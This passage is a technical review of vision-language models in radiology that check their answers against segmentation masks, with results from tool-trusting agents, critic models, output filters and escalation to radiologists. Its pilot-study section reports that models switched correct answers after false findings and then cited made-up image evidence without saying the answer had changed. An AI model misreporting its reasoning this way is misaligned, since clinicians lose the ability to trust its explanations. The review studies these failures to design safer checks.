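1. A simple statistical model scores each slice for signs of error, such as a weak edge at the mask's boundary or a sudden change in area from one slice to the next. A language model that accepts images then sets the cutoff for closer review.
2. On each selected slice, software draws boxes around suspicious regions. The language model can enlarge them, view them from other directions and request measurements, then decide whether the mask has missed tissue or included too much.
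3. Numerical checks compare its explanation with the measurements. A separate call to the same model re-examines doubtful cases without seeing the first conclusion.

The final score for most regions is

q̂ = 0.5q + 0.5v,

where q is the error probability from a classifier trained on reference scans and v is the score from the second examination. The system drops a finding if q̂ is below 0.30. For example, if q is 0.40 and v is 0.10, q̂ is 0.25 and the finding doesn't appear in the report.

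An and colleagues tested SERA with GPT-6 Astra on nine datasets, using masks from existing segmentation models, mainly TotalSegmentator. They compared it with three other methods for finding or correcting mask errors.

| Method | Flagged slices that contained an error | Slices with an error that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SERA | 76.0% | 74.2% |
| nnU-Net | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| QCResUNet | 69.4% | 69.6% |
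| RaMA | 72.4% | 33.2% |

SERA did best on the spleen and worst on MRI scans of the pancreas, where it flagged 59.3% of the faulty slices. Sending every slice to the language model instead of a selection raised the average from 74.2% to 77.9%, but used about 30 times as many tokens. Each reviewed slice cost about $0.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.03 with GPT-6.1 Terra, which was somewhat less accurate.

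In a segmentation cross-check, SERA could be the quality test that determines when the software should abstain. In the earlier example of degraded images, 15% of all answers were undetected errors. If all of these involved a faulty mask and SERA caught 74.2% of them, undetected errors would fall to about 4% of answers, and a person would review the errors SERA caught.

That is a best case. SERA's detection rate is measured per slice, and many of the errors it finds are too small to change a verdict, such as which kidney contains a cyst. The second examination uses the same language model as the first, so the two may share blind spots. The VLM under test may share them too if it belongs to the same model family. The test also covered only organs and the aorta. A faulty organ mask usually has visible signs, such as a boundary where the tissue doesn't change. But if a segmentation model misses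 a small lesion, the lesion mask is empty, and the organ mask around it may be correct.

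## What a model does when a tool contradicts it

Suppose a VLM correctly finds no pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, but a segmentation model draws a mask for one. In a segmentation cross-check, ordinary software would flag the disagreement. Many systems instead give the mask to the VLM and let it decide the answer. These systems are tool-using agents, which are language models or VLMs that call other models and use their outputs in their answers. One example is the Meissa agent, which treated a false mask as confirmation.

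A designer can let the VLM resolve the disagreement, train an agent to choose which tool to trust, filter tool outputs before the VLM receives them, or send the case to a person.

### Letting the VLM judge

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk of this approach on general images. Its agent, Qwen3-VL-30B, could call six tools, including a segmentation model and an object detector. The researchers made it choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output turned a wrong answer into a correct one in 11.8% of calls, and a correct answer into a wrong one in 9.9%.

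A VLM then judged whether a sample of the tool outputs were accurate. In 309 cases, the output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was correct. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample. It may also understate the effect of a direct contradiction, since a tool's mistake may have no bearing on the question.

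To isolate that effect in a controlled test, the researchers showed the model photographs of an object with a false message that a detector had found no such object. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.142, compared with 0.993 after a true message. Telling the model to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.461.

Some newer models resist false tool outputs better, according to a small pilot from August 2026. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. Each model first answered from the image alone, then had access to a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

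| Model | Correct first answers | Flip rate, tool | Flip rate, radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The low rates for the tool don't show good judgement. Sonnet 5 called the tool in 8 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in the other 7. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. Ignoring a tool protects a model from false masks, but it also removes the benefit of accurate ones. The comparison with the radiologist is also imperfect, because the models received the tool's finding as structured data after calling the tool, while the radiologist's finding came as ordinary text without a request.

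The models' explanations rarely revealed that their answers had changed. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described the diaphragm as having its normal dome shape. After the radiologist's false claim, it reported that the dome shape was gone and cited the image as evidence.

### Comparing answers with and without the mask

A system can make this judgement easier by keeping the VLM's original answer. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, present a system called TUNE that does this in three steps:

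1. The VLM answers from the image alone.
2. It answers again, separately, with a segmentation mask drawn on the image.
3. If the answers differ, a critic examines the image, the mask and both answers, and picks one. The critic is the same VLM with a different prompt.

In the study, adding the reference mask of the lungs on one set of chest X-rays corrected 8.1% of answers but made another 5.7% wrong, so a system might need the first answer even when the segmentation is accurate. For GPT-5.6, when the software drew the mask as measurement marks instead of a coloured overlay, accuracy rose by 14.7 points on the chest X-rays but fell by 6.0 points on images of polyps.

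Prompting the VLM to act as a critic lowered accuracy on all four datasets tested, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-9B on cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. Across seven datasets, the trained critic chose the correct answer in 79.9% of such cases, but in only 62.3% of those from VQA-RAD.

They also tested the trained system with random wrong masks on 2,494 questions.

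| Mask | Image alone | Mask added, no critic | TUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the segmentation model | 68.2% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| Random wrong mask | 68.2% | 64.2% | 68.6% |

Useful masks improved TUNE's performance, and wrong ones didn't reduce it on average. But a random mask may be easier to reject than a plausible mistake. The critic also can't help when both answers are wrong, which could happen if the software included a false clinical note in both prompts.

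### Learning which tool to trust

Another approach is to train an agent on many disagreements between tools. Huai, Yang and Li did this in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (February 2026) with TEA-CXA, a chest X-ray agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its two tools, MedGemma 4B and Lingshu-7B, were also VLMs.

During training, the agent had instructions to pick one tool at random when the two disagreed. Each attempt earned 1 point for a correct final answer and up to 0.2 for following the required format. Training then made a choice more likely if it had scored above the average for that question, so the agent could learn which tool was better for each kind of question.

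TEA-CXA answered 73.8% of 618 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. When the tools disagreed and one was right, it chose the right one 63.8% of the time, while the same model without this training did so 54.0% of the time.

The published percentages imply 174 such conflicts, and always trusting Lingshu would have been right in about 56% of them. The trained model therefore got about 13 more questions right than that rule would have. On the largest of the three question sets, TEA-CXA chose correctly in 56.3% of conflicts, only slightly better than chance.

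In May 2026, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, tried to make the choice depend more on the individual case. Their agent, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could consult six chest X-ray models. It then gave its own probability p that a finding was present. If y is 1 when the finding is present and 0 when it is absent, the main reward was

1 − (p − y)².

The agent gained another 0.1 if it was right when most of the tools it consulted were wrong, and lost 0.1 if it was wrong when most of them were right. If a finding is present but four of six tools miss it, an agent that answers 0.8 earns 0.96 + 0.1 = 1.06, while one that follows the majority and answers 0.2 earns 0.36. Both can also earn a small reward for format. Training included extra cases in which the tools disagreed, because the agent learns little about choosing between tools from cases in which all of them are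 right or all are wrong.

Average accuracy on six test sets was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for a majority vote and 74.7% for the best single tool. The advantage over voting was 9.3 points on one set but only 0.1 on another. Removing the reward for overruling the majority lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on the three sets used for that comparison.

Both agents learned from particular tools, so a hospital that updated a tool might have to retrain the agent. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes a similarly trained CT agent, acknowledges this limitation. Neither agent's study tested tampered images or misleading prompts, which could make a normally reliable tool fail.

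### Filtering outputs before the VLM receives them

ToolGate is a small classifier that decides whether to run each tool a VLM agent requests. It cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and token use by about a third, with little change in accuracy. However, it decides before the tool runs, so it can't reject a wrong output.

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) filters tool outputs with a separate checker. The checker receives the image and all the tool outputs, each with its supporting material, such as an outline drawn on the image, and judges whether that material supports the tool's finding. The VLM then answers from the image and the accepted outputs. The checker isn't given the VLM's answer or reasoning, so it can't favour outputs that agree with them.

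In a test on 400 photographs of the retina, BiomedParse, MedSAM and SAM each outlined the optic disc and the cup, the hollow at its centre, because a large cup relative to the disc can indicate glaucoma. Giving all three results to Qwen3-VL-8B turned 178 correct answers wrong. With no filter, its accuracy was 83% when all three results were accurate, 61% when one was wrong and below 50% when two or three were wrong.

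The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for this task and for pneumonia on 431 chest X-rays.

| Tool outputs | Glaucoma | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 |
| Random selection, same number as the checker accepted | 0.637 | 0.803 |
| Accepted by the checker | 0.730 | 0.837 |
| Agent calls tools and judges the outputs itself | 0.544 | 0.754 |

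The 178 new errors lowered balanced accuracy for glaucoma by only 0.009, so the tools must also have corrected a large share of the errors in one of the two groups. They probably made the model answer "glaucoma" more often, which would cause many false alarms but also find some cases the model had missed.

On glaucoma, the checker did much better than a random selection of the same size, so its benefit came from choosing better outputs, not just from showing the VLM fewer. It accepted 76% to 87% of the accurate outputs and only 19% to 22% of the wrong ones. On chest X-rays, where most of the tool outputs were useful, it did little better than accepting every output.

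In this study, the checker and the VLM were both Qwen3-VL-8B. Separating them keeps the VLM's reasoning from influencing the checker, but they still share an image encoder, and false text in the image would reach both.

External checks also help with tool failures that don't involve images. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced tool faults into patient-record tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The agents then failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time. Software that checked the tools' responses raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

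### Why more tools and agents may not help

Suppose three models each answer wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If all their errors come from relying on the same wrong mask, the vote is wrong in 20% of cases, the same as one model, and the agreement makes the wrong answer look better supported.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They gave the same unfiltered tool outputs to three systems in which several copies of Qwen3-VL-8B discussed each case. For glaucoma, the three systems had balanced accuracies between 0.586 and 0.650, while a version without tools scored 0.636. On the chest X-rays, all three did worse than one version that simply received every output.

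Discussion between AI agents often fails to bring in new evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases from six medical multi-agent systems. In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.8%, the role assigned to an agent, such as specialist, distorted the final decision. In 5.1%, the group overruled a correct minority.

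Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Additional tools help most when they fail on different cases, and even then the benefit levels off. Gan and colleagues' agent averaged 70.3% across three test sets with one tool, 77.6% with up to three, and 77.8% with up to six.

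### Deciding when to involve a person

A VLM's reported confidence is an unreliable signal for deciding which cases to send to a radiologist. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no model had a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of answers were wrong. With a 10% limit, Gemma 4 12B could handle 24.4% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%. Some of the apparent errors may be debatable, because the reference labels also counted changes caused by treatment.

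Disagreement is a more direct signal. *EVADE* (2026) withholds an answer if the VLM's reading of the whole image conflicts with its reading of an enlarged part. A segmentation cross-check compares the VLM with a separate model, so the two are less likely to make the same error. In both cases, the software must save the VLM's answer before it receives the second piece of evidence. Otherwise the VLM may adopt the tool's mistake, and the disagreement will disappear.

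In TUNE's results, the answers with and without the mask differed in about 154 of every 1,000 questions. In about 27 of these, one answer was correct but the critic chose the wrong one. Escalating all 154 to a radiologist could prevent those 27 errors. But both answers were wrong in about 98 of the 1,000 questions, and in at least 77 of those they were identical, so escalating only disagreements would have missed these errors.

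### What to show the radiologist

Radiologists can also follow a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks also greatly influenced inexperienced readers, but did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable.

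Warnings may not be enough to stop clinicians from following a system's incorrect advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that they did so on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

These results suggest that the radiologist should first examine the original scan and record a decision without seeing either model's answer. The software could then show:

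- the disputed claim and the VLM's answer from the image alone
- the segmentation mask, with an option to hide it
- the measurement and the rule that triggered the flag
- any sign that the scan or mask is of poor quality.

The display should show the disagreement rather than one combined answer. It should also give little weight to the VLM's explanation, since the Claude models in Roy and colleagues' pilot invented visual evidence for answers they had changed. None of the studies above tested this display.

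Showing the evidence behind an AI result can help radiologists read X-rays more accurately. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with AI that explained its output and 79.1% with AI that did not. Both groups found 90.4% of the cases with lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. But *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heat map doesn't prove that the AI's reasoning was sound.

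### The cost of false alarms

The time that false alarms take depends on how they reach the radiologist. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers a study of software for detecting bleeding on head CT scans, in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read scans with a false alarm. The researchers concluded that such delays could outweigh the benefits where scans are numerous and bleeding is rare. By contrast, the radiologist in the chest X-ray study described earlier reviewed disagreements in a separate batch, spending about three seconds on each.

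A check that raised 98 false alarms per 1,000 answers, as in the earlier example, would therefore take up about two hours at the first rate and five minutes at the second. Neither figure includes the effects of interruptions, unnecessary follow-up scans or ignored warnings.

### Missing evidence from clinical use

The main evidence from clinical use concerns software that detects a single condition. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), for example, tracked how often radiologists disagreed with deployed software that detects blood clots in the lungs. When the software found no clot, radiologists reported one in a steady 2% to 3% of cases. The study raises the possibility that radiologists come to rely too much on such software over time, so less disagreement might not mean better diagnoses.

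The tests of ToolGate, TUNE, TEA-CXA, Gan and colleagues' agent and Zhang and colleagues' filter all used stored images with known answers. They don't show how often disagreements would arise in a working hospital, how long radiologists would take to resolve them, or whether patients would benefit. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* notes that even for single-purpose detectors, usefulness depends on local disease rates and working practices as well as accuracy.

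A hospital trial could record the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. For a VLM with a segmentation check, it would also need to save the mask and the VLM's answer from the image alone. Researchers could then count how often each component corrected a wrong decision and how often it overturned a correct one.
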